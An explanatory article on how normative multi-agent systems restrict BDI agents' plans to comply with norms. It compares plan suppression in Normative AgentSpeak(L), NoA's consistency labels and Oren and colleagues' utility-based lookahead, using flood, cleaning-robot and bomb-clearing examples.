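# How normative multi-agent systems restrict agents' plans to secure compliance with norms

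## Norms, plans and plan instances

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that act on their own in a shared environment. Agents that each pursue their own goals can together produce results that nobody wants, so designers often add norms, which are rules of the agents' society about what an agent must or must not do. Researchers call a system with such rules a normative multi-agent system. *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, gives the example of a smart road, where autonomous cars are the agents and the norms include speed limits and lane closures.

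An agent may be able to break a norm, unlike an ordinary restriction in a program. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, describe norms as flexible constraints. Agents usually obey them, which makes behaviour predictable, but an agent can depart from a norm when obeying it would have unacceptable consequences. The paper gives the example of people who broke COVID lockdowns because they felt they needed to see their families.

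Much of the work on how a single agent should handle norms concerns agents that choose from ready-made plans. Such an agent picks a plan and fills in its details before it acts, and a norm can affect both steps.

### How a BDI agent chooses what to do

BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's beliefs are what it currently holds to be true about the world, its desires (or goals) are the states it seeks to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. A programmer usually writes a BDI agent's plans beforehand and stores them in a plan library, and the agent picks from the library as events occur.

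Each plan has an invocation condition (the event that calls for the plan), a context condition (what must be true for the plan to make sense) and a body (the steps). A step is either an action or a subgoal, and for a subgoal the agent selects another plan from the library. Researchers often draw the library as a goal-plan tree, in which the children of each goal are the alternative plans for achieving it, and the children of each plan are its subgoals and actions.

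Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, work with a flood. Software assistants support an emergency team in a region of numbered areas, and one plan in their library looks like this:

- **Invocation condition:** the agent comes to believe that flooding in area X has reached a medium level.
- **Context condition:** X is a high-risk area (it contains, say, a hospital or a prison), areas Y and Z are not, and Y < Z.
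- **Body:** isolate(X), evacuate(X, Y), deploy(Z, X).

The agent closes area X to newcomers, moves everyone in it to area Y, and brings emergency staff from area Z. In an earlier version, in *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012), the last step reroutes traffic through Z instead. X, Y and Z are variables, so the plan in the library is a template, which the agent turns into something it can carry out.

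1. An event arrives. The agent learns that flooding in area 1 is at a medium level, and the event joins a queue.
2. The agent compares the event with the invocation conditions in its library. The flood plan is relevant, because setting X = 1 makes its invocation condition identical to the event.
3. The agent checks the context condition against its beliefs. It believes that area 1 is high-risk and that areas 2, 3, 4 and 5 are not, so the plan is applicable as well as relevant.
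4. The same check supplies values for Y and Z. A list of such values is a substitution, for instance X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 3. A plan together with a substitution for its variables is a plan instance.
5. The agent selects one instance and commits to it. The instance is now an intention, which records the substitution and the steps that remain.
6. The agent carries out a step, takes in new events and starts again.

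In the flood, step 4 yields six instances. X is 1 in all of them, and the pair (Y, Z) can be (2, 3), (2, 4), (2, 5), (3, 4), (3, 5) or (4, 5). The basic cycle doesn't specify how the agent should choose among them. Dignum, Morley and colleagues observe in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* that working systems use numerical weights, preference orderings or strategies fixed in the code. None of these reflects what the agent's society permits unless a programmer has added that by hand.

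### Obligations, prohibitions and constraints

An obligation requires an action or a state of the world, and a prohibition forbids one. The difference between actions and states matters because a norm about a state alone cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful ways of reaching it. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that no law forbids being under the influence of opiates, but a person who reaches that state by taking heroin has broken the law, while one who reaches it by taking prescribed morphine has not.

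Most norms apply only some of the time. The activation condition is the set of facts that brings a norm into force, and the expiration condition is the set of facts that ends it. The flood scenario has two norms:

- A prohibition, F evacuate(X, Y), which activates when area Y becomes unsafe and expires when Y is safe again.
- An obligation, O deploy(Z, X) ∘ {X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3}, which activates when area X is high-risk and empty of people, and expires once X is secure.

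These norms, like plans, are templates. When the agent comes to believe that area 2 is unsafe, it sets Y to 2 and obtains an active norm, F evacuate(X, 2), which lasts until area 2 is safe. If area 3 also becomes unsafe, the agent obtains a second active norm with its own expiration condition, so the ban on area 3 remains when the agent learns that area 2 is safe again.

The obligation also carries a constraint. In the notation φ ∘ Γ, φ is an action or a state and Γ is a set of conditions on the values of its variables. For area 1 the obligation becomes O deploy(Z, 1) ∘ {2 ≤ Z ≤ 4}, so staff must come from area 2, 3 or 4, the areas that count as nearby. Without constraints, a designer would have to write either a blanket norm that covers too much or a separate norm for every combination of values. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example move(b1, X, Y) ∘ (100 ≤ X ≤ 500 ∧ 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45). If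 the coordinates are whole numbers, one prohibition in this form replaces 16,441 separate ones.

An agent fulfils an obligation by acting once with any values that satisfy the constraint Γ, whereas it violates a prohibition if it ever acts with such values while the norm is active. Fulfilment of an obligation and violation of a prohibition can be detected as soon as the agent acts, but failure to fulfil an obligation and compliance with a prohibition become certain only when the norm expires.

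Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues read the notation differently in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*. For them, an obligation on φ ∘ Γ requires only that if the agent does φ, it chooses values that satisfy Γ. An agent that never sent any staff to area 1 would therefore break the flood obligation on the first reading but comply with it on the second. Oren and colleagues also use permissions, which they treat as exceptions to obligations and prohibitions.

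### Restricting a plan and restricting its instances

Suppose area 2 is unsafe, so the prohibition F evacuate(X, 2) is in force. The instance with Y = 2 violates the norm because it contains the action evacuate(1, 2). The instance with Y = 3 comes from the same plan but contains evacuate(1, 3), which the norm does not prohibit. Of the six instances, the norm rules out only the three with Y = 2.

An agent could also comply through plan suppression, which makes the whole flood plan unavailable while the norm is in force. It would obey the prohibition but lose three lawful ways of evacuating area 1. If the library held no other plan for a flood, the people there would stay where they were, although no norm required that. Meneguzzi and colleagues criticized earlier designs for this in 2012, arguing that such designs limited an agent's autonomy more than the norms demanded. They proposed leaving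 the plan in the library and restricting only the instances that would break a norm.

Working with instances requires the agent to know which norms will be in force when each step is due. In the flood model, area 2 is safe when the agent chooses an instance, but the plan's first step, isolating area 1, makes area 2 unsafe. An agent that considered only the norms active when it chose would find all six instances free of violations, and might then break the prohibition at its second step. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore simulate each instance before scoring it by the norms it would keep and break.

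Adding "Y is safe" to the plan's context condition would not rule out the instance with Y = 2, because the agent checks that condition before it takes the plan's first step, while area 2 is still safe. The addition would exclude only areas that were already unsafe, and the agent could not use the plan to evacuate people to one of them even if every other area were worse. In such cases, the context condition would remove the agent's ability to break the rule.

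### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible and responds when it occurs, usually with a sanction such as a fine. On the smart road of Dybalova and colleagues, closing a lane is regimentation and fining a speeding car is enforcement.

They also separate norms that programmers build into the agents from norms that outside components apply. A manufacturer can program a car not to exceed the speed limit, or roadside cameras can measure speeds and record which cars broke the limit, whatever those cars' programs contain. Outside components cannot regiment every norm. For example, speed bumps would hold cars to the limit, but they are impractical on a highway. If norms exist only inside the agents, it is unclear who would notice a violation or make up for it.

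Dybalova and colleagues use an outside program to monitor the environment, determine which norms have become active and post each one, with its sanction and any deadline, to a shared memory. The agent concerned reads the norm as a new event and weighs the sanction against its own goals. Such an agent is called norm-aware because it takes norms into account when deciding what to do, though it may decide to break one.

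Dignum and colleagues had already argued for leaving that decision to the agent. If norms simply filtered an agent's goals, they reasoned, the agent would obey whenever it could, and would never choose to obey for a reason. In their example, an academic's department expects everyone to attend its weekly seminar, but today the academic is also obliged to make a telephone call at the same time. A filter provides no way to decide which obligation should take priority.

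The distinction between regimentation and enforcement also applies to an agent's choice among plan instances. An agent regiments itself if it discards every instance with a foreseeable violation. If it only ranks those instances lower, it can still select one when the goal is worth more than the penalty. Self-regimentation is weaker than a closed lane because it depends on the agent's beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes area 2 is safe will not discard the instance with Y = 2.

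### Why plans cannot contain every norm in advance

Dignum and colleagues argue against writing norms directly into an agent's plans, although a programmer who knew all the norms could do this to spare the agent from reasoning about them. Circumstances change, which can make a norm obsolete or require changing it, and the agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms.

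Oren and colleagues trace the difficulty to the plan library. The designer writes each plan for a goal before the agent has entered any particular society, and cannot foresee every restriction the agent will meet there. In their example, a plan for building a refugee camp accounts for the terrain but assumes plentiful fuel. The plan may be unusable where fuel is short, but a prohibition on long drives once the camp is built can make it usable again without being rewritten.

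Even a single person's norms are hard to collect in advance. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe a woman, Karli, who tells an AI assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she allows it to tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, and after she has children, she requires it to share her health conditions with them. Each new instruction changes the effect of the one before, and Olson and colleagues think it difficult, if not impossible, for people to state all such exceptions at the start.

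Their solution still puts a check in the plan, as a precondition that the person concerned currently regards the action as permissible. The agent works out whether this holds from everything that person has said so far, so the designer writes the check once and its result changes as the instructions do. The designer also has to decide what the agent should presume when the person has said nothing about an action. Olson and colleagues suggest that it should presume sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, to be forbidden, and simple ones, such as walking, to be allowed.

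### Where a norm can act

If a norm is not part of the plan, the agent has to take it into account at some other point in its reasoning. Researchers have used six such points, and the flood example can illustrate each of them.

| Point | Effect of the norm | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Plan library | A whole plan becomes unavailable | The agent loses the flood plan until area 2 is safe |
| Variable values | Some values drop out | Y can be 3 or 4, but not 2 |
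| Choice among instances | Instances rank higher or lower | Y = 2 counts against an instance but remains possible |
| Schedule | Plans run earlier or later, or give way to others | Staff must reach area 1 by a deadline, so a less urgent plan waits |
| Running intention | A plan already under way stops or changes | Area 3 becomes unsafe after the agent has committed to Y = 3 |
| Making of new plans | A planner looks for a sequence of actions that complies | No instance in the library complies, so the agent needs a new plan |

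An agent can withdraw a plan from its library without knowing the values of the plan's variables, which makes this method simple but coarse. To judge a plan instance, the agent needs those values and a forecast of each step's effects. Once the plan is running, the agent can respond to events that were not forecast, but it may already have taken steps it cannot undo.

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes coding agents that check norms at three points. An agent first examines its goal and rejects or revises it if it would break a norm, for example by storing user inputs against a privacy rule. It then filters out plans that break a norm and selects one that complies. If a violation still occurs during execution, a monitor inside the agent detects it and starts a remedy, such as redacting the sensitive data.

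## Withdrawing whole plans from an agent's library

The simplest way for an agent to obey a prohibition is to stop using any plan that could break it. Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's 2009 system, Normative AgentSpeak(L), lets a BDI agent remove such plans from its library when a prohibition comes into force and restore them when the prohibition ends. An earlier architecture, NoA, also compared plans with norms, but it left every plan in place and flagged for the agent those that would cause a violation.

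### How NoA labels plans

Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) designed the NoA architecture for agents that carry out business contracts. Obligations motivate such an agent to act, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. According to Tufiş and Ganascia's *Normative rational agents*, a NoA norm specifies a role, the activity the norm regulates, and the conditions under which it starts and stops applying.

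NoA agents choose from ready-made plans, as BDI agents do, and each plan comes with an explicit list of its effects. Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, use these lists to define when a plan is consistent with the norms in force. Let A be the set of forbidden actions, S the set of forbidden states and G the set of states that the agent must bring about. A plan p is consistent if it passes three tests:

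- p is not a forbidden action: p ∉ A.
- p does not bring about a forbidden state: S ∩ effects(p) = ∅.
- p does not undo a state that the agent must achieve: G ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅.

The agent then applies these tests to every plan that would fulfil an obligation. If all of these plans are consistent, the obligation is strongly consistent. If at least one is, the obligation is weakly consistent, and the agent can still fulfil it without breaking another norm. If none is, the obligation is inconsistent, and the agent has to break some norm whatever it does.

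Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate this with toy blocks. The action shift(X, Y, Z) moves block X from Y to Z, where X can be a or b, Y can be r or s, and Z can be u or v, giving eight possible moves. A prohibition on shift(a, Y, Z) covers the four that move block a. If the agent is also obliged to perform shift(a, r, Z), with either value of Z, only shift(a, r, u) and shift(a, r, v) would fulfil the obligation. The prohibition covers both, so the obligation is inconsistent.

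The parties could remove the conflict by narrowing the prohibition to shift(a, s, Z), which would make both moves lawful and the obligation strongly consistent. They could instead widen the obligation to any shift. The agent could then fulfil it lawfully by moving block b, though not by moving block a, so the obligation would be weakly consistent. Or they could keep both norms and add a permission that overrides the prohibition. The obligation would then be weakly consistent if the permission covers one of the two required moves, and strongly consistent if it covers both.

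In this example, NoA distinguishes between instances of the same plan, since shift(a, r, u) fails the test and shift(b, r, u) passes. Tufiş and Ganascia state the test explicitly for plan instances, and they remove any effects that a permission allows from the forbidden effects before making the comparison.

NoA keeps inconsistent plans available to the agent. It labels each candidate plan with the norms concerned, and the agent decides whether to obey them. Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a research institute that has contracted to analyse a company's data and keep it confidential. One computing service is free but requires its users to publish their data. The other keeps data private but charges more than the contract lets the institute spend. Using either service would break the contract, so an agent that discarded inconsistent plans would have no options left. With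 the labels, the agent can identify the clauses that each option would violate, and the institute can ask the company to lift the confidentiality clause or to pay for the commercial service.

Accounts differ on whether NoA excludes actions that violate a norm. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, write that the original architecture excluded them and that a later extension introduced the labels. Kollingbaum and Norman's 2003 summary, that prohibitions restrict an agent's behaviour, fits either account. The later version is not in doubt, since Kollingbaum and colleagues state that NoA agents do not filter out inconsistent options.

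It is harder to establish how well NoA works in practice. Kollingbaum and Norman applied it to automated business transactions as a test, but when Meneguzzi and colleagues reviewed the architecture in 2015, they found no reported testing or evaluation, and no guarantee that its procedures would always finish or give correct answers.

### How an accepted norm changes the library

AgentSpeak(L) is a programming language for BDI agents. It has no built-in way to handle norms, so Meneguzzi and Luck extended its interpreter, the program that runs the agent.

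In this approach, a norm has the form norm(Activation, Expiration, Norm), where the last argument is an obligation or a prohibition. The agent receives norms the same way it receives other information about its environment, so a new one can arrive at any time while it is running. It first decides whether to accept the norm. If it declines, nothing changes. If it accepts, its response depends on which of the activation and expiration conditions already hold.

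| Activation condition | Expiration condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does not hold | Does not hold | The agent prepares to respond when the norm comes into force |
| Holds | Does not hold | The norm is in force, and the agent changes its plans at once |
| Holds | Holds | The norm has already ended, and the agent changes nothing |
| Does not hold | Holds | The norm would end as soon as it began, and the agent changes nothing |

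In AgentSpeak(L), the agent can wait for the activation condition with an ordinary plan that is invoked when the agent learns the condition has become true. A similar plan can respond to the expiration condition.

When an agent receives an obligation, it adds a new plan to its library. For example, a cleaning robot that must lock the front door once the last employee has left gains a plan whose trigger is the last employee's departure and whose body is the action of locking the door. If the obligation concerns a state, such as the building being secure, the body sets that state as a goal, and the robot looks in its library for a way to achieve it. The new plan gives the robot a reason to act but doesn't teach it how, so a robot with no plan for securing a building would still fail.

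A prohibition calls for more work:

1. The agent goes through its current intentions and drops any that would violate the prohibition.
2. It goes through its library and compares each plan with the forbidden action or state.
3. It removes every plan that matches and stores it outside the library, where the agent cannot select it.
4. When the prohibition expires, it returns the stored plans to the library.

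An ordinary AgentSpeak(L) action affects the environment, for example by moving a robot or locking a door. The procedure above requires the agent to treat its own plans as data, so Meneguzzi and Luck added what they call meta-level actions, which operate on the agent's program. With these, an agent can retrieve its plans, examine their parts, and add or remove plans. It also needs to be able to inspect and drop its intentions. A plan can include such operations as steps, so the plan triggered when a prohibition comes into force can start the search for offending plans.

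Withdrawing plans creates extra work for the agent only when a norm arrives, comes into force or ends. In between, the agent chooses plans as before, without checking each choice against a list of norms. The designer also doesn't need to know the norms in advance, as they would if the norms were written into the plans.

### The cleaning robot and the classified room

Meneguzzi and Luck's example of a cleaning robot shows the method's weakness. One room in the robot's building is classified, and a prohibition forbids the robot from being there, a state written in(classifRoom). The robot's library contains a general plan, clean(R), for cleaning any room R. The plan has the effect in(R), because the robot has to enter a room to clean it.

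When the prohibition comes into force, the robot compares in(R) with in(classifRoom). The two match under the substitution R = classifRoom, so the robot removes clean(R) from its library.

But the robot also uses clean(R) for the kitchen, the lobby and every other room. In a building of twenty rooms, withdrawing the plan to stop the robot from cleaning one room also stops it from cleaning the nineteen where cleaning is allowed, until the prohibition expires.

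NoA's test gives a different result on the same case. Suppose the robot must clean the kitchen. The instance clean(kitchen) is consistent because no norm forbids its effect, in(kitchen). Since this instance is the robot's only way of fulfilling the obligation, the obligation is strongly consistent. The two norms do not conflict, but suppressing the plan to comply with one forces the robot to violate the other.

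The difference comes from when each agent compares the norm with its plan. The robot does so before the plan's variable, R, has a value, so it can establish only that some instance of the plan would violate the norm, not which one.

A designer could avoid the problem by writing a separate plan for each of the twenty rooms. The robot would then lose clean(classifRoom) and keep the other nineteen plans. This is manageable with one variable, but each further variable multiplies the number of plans. If the robot also had to choose among five cleaning products, the designer would need a hundred plans instead of one. A prohibition on using bleach in the classified room would then remove one plan, whereas with a single general plan it would rule out all hundred combinations of room and product.

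In a 2015 paper that Luck also co-wrote, Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledged that norms in Normative AgentSpeak(L) can refer only to very specific instances of a plan or to all of its instances. They called this limitation a serious obstacle to wide adoption and addressed it by attaching constraints to a plan's steps.

Suppression does no harm of this kind when every instance of a plan would break the norm. If a norm forbids running a vacuum cleaner anywhere in the building during an examination, and clean(R) always involves vacuuming, the robot has no lawful use for the plan and loses nothing by removing it. Whether withdrawing a plan is excessive therefore depends on the norm as well as on the method. Withdrawal is excessive when the norm applies only to particular values of a variable, as the norms in the flood example do.

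### Plans that call other plans

Because plans depend on other plans for their subgoals, removing one can disable others. Suppose the robot's evening round is a plan to clean the lobby, clean the kitchen and then empty the bins. The first step is a subgoal that only clean(R) can achieve. After the robot suppresses clean(R), the evening round may remain in the library and look usable, because its own invocation and context conditions are unaffected. The robot would then start the round, fail at the first step and never empty the bins, even though emptying them involves neither clean(R) nor the classified room.

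The comparison can also miss a plan that should be removed. To match a plan against a forbidden state, the agent must know which states the plan brings about. NoA plans list their effects, but Meneguzzi and colleagues note that most BDI interpreters have no formal account of what an action does. The agent sends the action to the environment, which determines the result. If the robot's plan for fetching supplies takes it through the classified room, but nobody has recorded in(classifRoom) among the plan's effects, the robot will keep the plan and may enter the room by following it.

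### Conditions that become true again

The design assumes that an activation or expiration condition becomes true only once. This simplifies bookkeeping because each norm goes from inactive to in force to expired, and the agent can discard it once it expires.

Many norms take effect repeatedly. Suppose the robot is prohibited from entering the classified room only during confidential meetings. It suppresses clean(R) for a meeting on Monday and restores it afterward. If it treated Monday's expiration as the end of the norm, it would keep the plan when another meeting began on Tuesday and could walk in on it. The flood prohibition would raise the same difficulty, since an area that has become safe can become unsafe again. The society could send the robot a new norm for each meeting, but somebody would have to remember to do so, and the robot would have to accept it each time.

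Restoring a plan also needs care when two prohibitions overlap. Suppose one forbids the classified room until Wednesday and another forbids the laboratory until Friday. Either is enough to remove clean(R). If the robot restored the plan on Wednesday, when the first prohibition ended, it could enter the laboratory two days too early. A reliable implementation has to record every norm that blocks a stored plan, or recheck the plan against all active norms before restoring it.

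A related problem arises when an obligation adds plans to the library. If the robot searches the library only when a prohibition comes into force, it won't examine plans added later. While the prohibition is active, the robot could then accept an obligation to check the classified room's smoke alarm and gain a new plan for doing what the prohibition forbids. Kollingbaum and colleagues designed NoA with such cases in mind. They argue that nobody can guarantee an agent will be free of conflicts, even in simple scenarios, so the agent must be able to detect and resolve them.

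### Deciding once whether to obey

An agent in Normative AgentSpeak(L) can reject a norm, but it decides whether to do so before the mechanism starts. The mechanism doesn't determine how the agent should decide, and it gives the agent no later chance to weigh a particular violation against its benefits.

Suppose a pipe bursts in the classified room after the robot has accepted the prohibition. Mopping up the water might be worth a reprimand, but the robot has suppressed its plan for cleaning the room, so it never compares the damage with the penalty. While the norm is in force, the robot cannot deliberately use that plan to break it. A NoA agent in the same position would still have the plan in its library, labelled with its link to the prohibition, and could decide to clean the room.

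For this reason Yan and colleagues class Normative AgentSpeak(L) among the architectures that regiment norms. The label fits once the agent has accepted a norm. Nothing compels the agent to accept one, however, so its society cannot rely on the mechanism to make an unwilling agent comply. The robot's one major choice is whether to accept the norm, and it must decide before it knows about the burst pipe.

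Some designers may want to withdraw plans entirely. If entering the classified room could never be justified, there is no reason to let the robot reconsider, and removing the plan is a stronger safeguard than giving it a low score. However, this safeguard covers only plans whose effects somebody has recorded correctly.

An agent can also modify a plan to comply with a norm instead of giving the plan up. Winikoff and colleagues consider a traveller who must hold a valid ticket to use public transport. Withdrawing the public transport plan would prevent fare-dodging but also prevent the journey. Adding a ticket-buying step to the plan would let the traveller make the journey and comply with the norm.

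### The evidence for the method

Meneguzzi and Luck's working implementation shows that an agent can edit its library in this way while running. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention in 2015 that the code is open source. They give no figures for how long the search takes in a large library, how many violations it prevents or how many lawful plan instances it removes. The last figure would matter most, because the cleaning robot shows that this loss can be large but not how often real norms and libraries would cause it. Their criticism of NoA for its shortage of measurements therefore also applies to the 2009 system.

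### Intentions dropped halfway

Removing a plan from the library affects only future choices. If the robot is already cleaning the classified room when the prohibition comes into force, it also drops its current intention, which violates the norm.

A robot that drops the plan clean(R) while inside the room still violates the norm, because the norm forbids being inside. To comply, it must also leave, which may have been the last action of the plan it dropped. Stopping partway may also leave a wet floor or a door propped open. When the prohibition expires, the robot gets the plan back, but it won't finish the floor unless something raises the goal again.

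Because an intention's variables already have values, an agent can compare norms with intentions more precisely than with plans in the library. If the robot is cleaning the kitchen when the prohibition starts, its intention has the effect in(kitchen), which does not match in(classifRoom), so it need not stop. It could finish the kitchen but then be unable to start on the lobby.

Tufiş and Ganascia propose that an agent should compare a new norm with its current intentions before adopting it. If they conflict, the agent predicts the consequences of each course and avoids the one with the worst outcome, which may mean breaking the norm. A robot that reasoned this way could finish mopping a dangerous spill before it left the room. The proposal has not been tested quantitatively. Tufiş and Ganascia consider such an evaluation difficult and illustrate the idea with a scenario from science fiction.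 The robot would also have to predict the consequences of stopping at each point, whereas the 2009 mechanism requires only that it recognize a match.

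## Choosing variable values when norms change during a plan

An agent can keep a plan in its library and still comply with a norm by limiting the values it gives the plan's variables. This is difficult when two steps share a variable, because a value that is lawful in an early step may be unlawful in a later one. The agent's own actions can also bring new norms into force partway through the plan. In a 2011 paper, Oren and colleagues described an agent that looks ahead through the whole plan before committing to any values.

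### Plans as trees of actions

The agent's plan is a tree with two kinds of branching. At an AND node the agent must carry out every branch, and at an OR node it carries out one branch of its choice. The plan for building a refugee camp at position (X, Y) uses both:

- **All of these:**
  - intel(X, Y): gather intelligence about the site
  - **One of these:**
    - selfClear(X, Y): clear the site itself
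    - outsourceClear(X, Y): have another organisation clear it
  - b_camp(X, Y): build the camp
  - b_roads(X, Y): build the roads

The agent has to choose who clears the site and where the site is. Every step contains the same X and Y, so once the agent has gathered intelligence about a position, it must clear and build there. A designer can write a constraint such as X < 5 into the plan, and the agent cannot violate it. Norms also constrain X and Y, but the agent can violate a norm and accept the consequences.

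### Obligations about how to act

An obligation in this system limits how the agent performs an action, without requiring the action. Under the obligation O selfClear(X, Y) ∘ {X ≤ 8, Y = 2}, for example, an agent that performs selfClear(5, 2) complies, and one that performs selfClear(20, 5) commits a violation. An agent that hires another organisation instead cannot violate the obligation, because it never performs selfClear.

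This reading suits an agent choosing values for a plan's variables, because each norm translates directly into limits on those values. But it also makes obligations easy to avoid. To stop anyone from clearing land beyond X = 8, the society would need another obligation covering outsourceClear. The notation also cannot express a plain duty to act. Oren and colleagues planned to add such obligations, which applications like electronic contracts would need.

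### Permissions as exceptions

Permissions serve only as exceptions, so each one matters only alongside a norm that it relaxes. Suppose an agent that clears a site must choose X < 30 and Y = 20, but also has the permission P selfClear(X, Y) ∘ {X < 40}. It can then clear a site at X = 35 without committing a violation. Using a permission may still have a drawback. For example, an agent permitted to build the camp further away than normal might lose some of its society's trust by doing so.

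The permission above does not mention Y, so under the paper's definition, selfClear(35, 7) is not a violation either, even though the obligation required Y = 20. To relax only the limit on X, the designer would have to repeat the condition on Y in the permission.

### When norms conflict

Several norms can apply to the same action. Oren and colleagues define a set of norms as being in conflict if no choice of values makes the following formula true:

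(every obligation's constraints hold ∧ no prohibition's constraints hold) ∨ some permission's constraints hold

A prohibition applies only when all its constraints hold. If the agent must not build where 5 ≤ X ≤ 60, it complies by choosing an X below 5 or above 60.

The formula covers the whole set of norms at once, but Santos, Zahn and colleagues report in their survey, *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, that all the detection methods they describe compare norms two at a time. Pairwise comparison can miss a conflict. Suppose staff for the flooded area 1 must come from area 2, 3 or 4, and three separate prohibitions each rule out one of those areas. The agent can comply with any three of these four norms, so comparing them in pairs reveals no conflict, but all four together leave it no lawful choice.

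### How an action changes the norms in force

Normative rules add and remove norms. The left side of a rule names at most one action and any number of norms, and the right side lists the norms to add (⊕) or remove (⊖). For example, the rule intel(20, 5) ⇒ ⊕ O selfClear(X, Y) ∘ {X ≤ 8, Y = 2} creates an obligation when the agent gathers intelligence at position (20, 5). In the refugee-camp plan, the agent has already settled on X = 20 and Y = 5, so it would break the obligation if it cleared the site itself. It can outsource the work or accept the violation. It can also avoid the problem by choosing another site at the start.

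One norm can also trigger another. For instance, a rule can give the agent an obligation concerning the road whenever it has one concerning the camp.

To plan ahead, the agent needs to know which norms will be in force after an action whose values it has not yet chosen. It keeps track of two things, the current norms and the constraints it has already accepted on its variables. Oren and colleagues call this pair an enactment state. They give three rules as an example:

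- intel(X, Y) ⇒ ⊕ω₁
- intel(5, 6) ⇒ ⊕ω₂
- intel(7, 8) ⇒ ⊕ω₃

The agent calculates the possible states as follows:

1. It collects the rules that the action might trigger, in this case all three.
2. It lists every combination of those rules, including the empty one. Three rules give eight combinations.
3. For each combination, it works out which values would trigger exactly those rules. It combines the constraints it has already accepted with the conditions of the rules in the combination and the negated conditions of the rules left out.
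4. If no values meet all these conditions, it discards the combination. Otherwise it adds and removes norms as the rules direct and records the result as a possible state.
5. It removes any state that a more complete one makes redundant.

| Rules triggered | Values required | Norms added |
|---|---|---|
| intel(X, Y) only | Any pair except (5, 6) and (7, 8) | ω₁ |
| intel(X, Y) and intel(5, 6) | (5, 6) | ω₁ and ω₂ |
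| intel(X, Y) and intel(7, 8) | (7, 8) | ω₁ and ω₃ |
| All three | (5, 6) and (7, 8) at once | Impossible |
| Any of the four combinations without intel(X, Y) | None, since every intel action triggers this rule | Impossible |

Five of the eight combinations fail, which leaves three possible states. Each state comes with the values that lead to it, so an agent that wants to avoid ω₂ knows not to choose (5, 6).

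The difficulty is the number of combinations. Each rule can be either triggered or not, so n rules give 2ⁿ combinations. Ten rules give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, and the agent repeats the calculation for each action it considers.

### Weighing compliance against violation

The agent chooses among these possibilities by their total utility, a number for how good an outcome is. The total starts with a base utility for carrying out the plan. Complying with an obligation or prohibition can raise it, while violating a norm, using a permission or performing an action can lower it.

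The agent searches by repeatedly extending the partial version of the plan that has the highest utility so far. For the next action in that version, it finds the norms that apply and considers obeying each subset of them. It adds that subset's constraints to those it has already accepted. If some values satisfy all the constraints, it updates the utility, calculates the possible states and moves on to the following action. An agent that never breaks norms can use the same procedure but consider only the full set of applicable norms.

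Oren and colleagues use the sequence a(X), b(Y), c(X, Z) to show that the search must cover the whole plan, because a limit on X accepted for the first action still applies to the third. The norms and numbers in the following example are invented. An agent surveys a site X kilometres from a river, hires contractor Y and builds a camp of Z tents on the site, where X is a whole number from 1 to 8. The plan has a base utility of 30.

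- Surveyors must stay within 4 kilometres of the river, so O survey(X) ∘ {X ≤ 4}. Compliance is worth 2 and a violation costs 6.
- Hiring a contractor triggers a safety norm, O build(X, Z) ∘ {X ≥ 4}. Compliance is worth 10 and a violation costs 20.

| Site | Survey norm | Building norm | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, 2 or 3 | Complies (+2) | Violates (−20) | 12 |
| X = 4 | Complies (+2) | Complies (+10) | 42 |
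| X = 5 to 8 | Violates (−6) | Complies (+10) | 34 |

The safety norm is not yet in force when the agent makes its survey. If the agent considers only the current norms, it might choose X = 2, which is permitted for the survey but leads to a serious violation two steps later. If it instead searches the whole plan, it carries the limit X ≤ 4 forward, combines it with X ≥ 4 and finds X = 4, the only site that satisfies both norms.

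If the safety norm instead requires X ≥ 7, with the same rewards and costs, no site satisfies both norms. After the survey step, obeying looks better, with a utility of 32 against 24 for a violation. But when the agent follows the compliant branch to the building step, that branch's utility falls to 12. The agent then returns to the other branch, whose utility rises to 34, so it surveys at 7 or 8 kilometres and deliberately breaks the lesser norm.

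One line of the published algorithm joins a permission by "or" to all the constraints accumulated so far, including values the agent chose in earlier steps. If this line is taken literally, a permission to clear land at X < 40 could let an agent clear a different site from the one it has already surveyed. An implementation would have to let permissions relax other norms without undoing the agent's earlier choices.

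### The bomb-clearing test

Oren and colleagues implemented the system in Prolog and tested it on a simulated grid. Each tile was empty or held a bomb that was either moderately or very dangerous. The agent's only plan was to scan its surroundings, move one tile or stay put, and then do nothing, pick up a bomb or trigger an explosion up to two tiles away.

Ten normative rules governed the agent's behaviour. Some kept it inside the area, prohibited it from stepping onto dangerous bombs and from causing explosions within one tile of itself, and obliged it to blow up dangerous bombs and pick up the others. The remaining rules removed norms that no longer applied. The agent earned 10 for blowing up a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It lost 100 for causing an explosion too close to itself and 1 for stepping onto a dangerous bomb.

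These rewards give the agent a reason to act, which the obligations cannot do. Under the paper's interpretation, an obligation to blow up a bomb only limits how the agent triggers an explosion, so an agent that always chose to do nothing would violate no such obligation but would earn no reward.

When surrounded by dangerous bombs, the norm-aware agent did better than a strictly obedient one. The obedient agent stayed still, because every move would take it onto a bomb and it was too close to the neighbouring bombs to blow any of them up. The norm-aware agent stepped onto one of the bombs, for a penalty of 1, which put the bomb on the opposite side two tiles away. It then blew that bomb up for a reward of 10 and was free to move around.

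The two agents behaved differently only in this situation and in similar cases at the edges and corners of the grid, so the norm-aware agent was only slightly better across randomly generated grids. The paper does not give the size of the difference or the number of grids. It also reports that an agent without norms performed poorly, often walking onto bombs and setting off explosions nearby, but gives no score for it either. The test does show that changing the norms can change an agent's behaviour while its plan stays the same.

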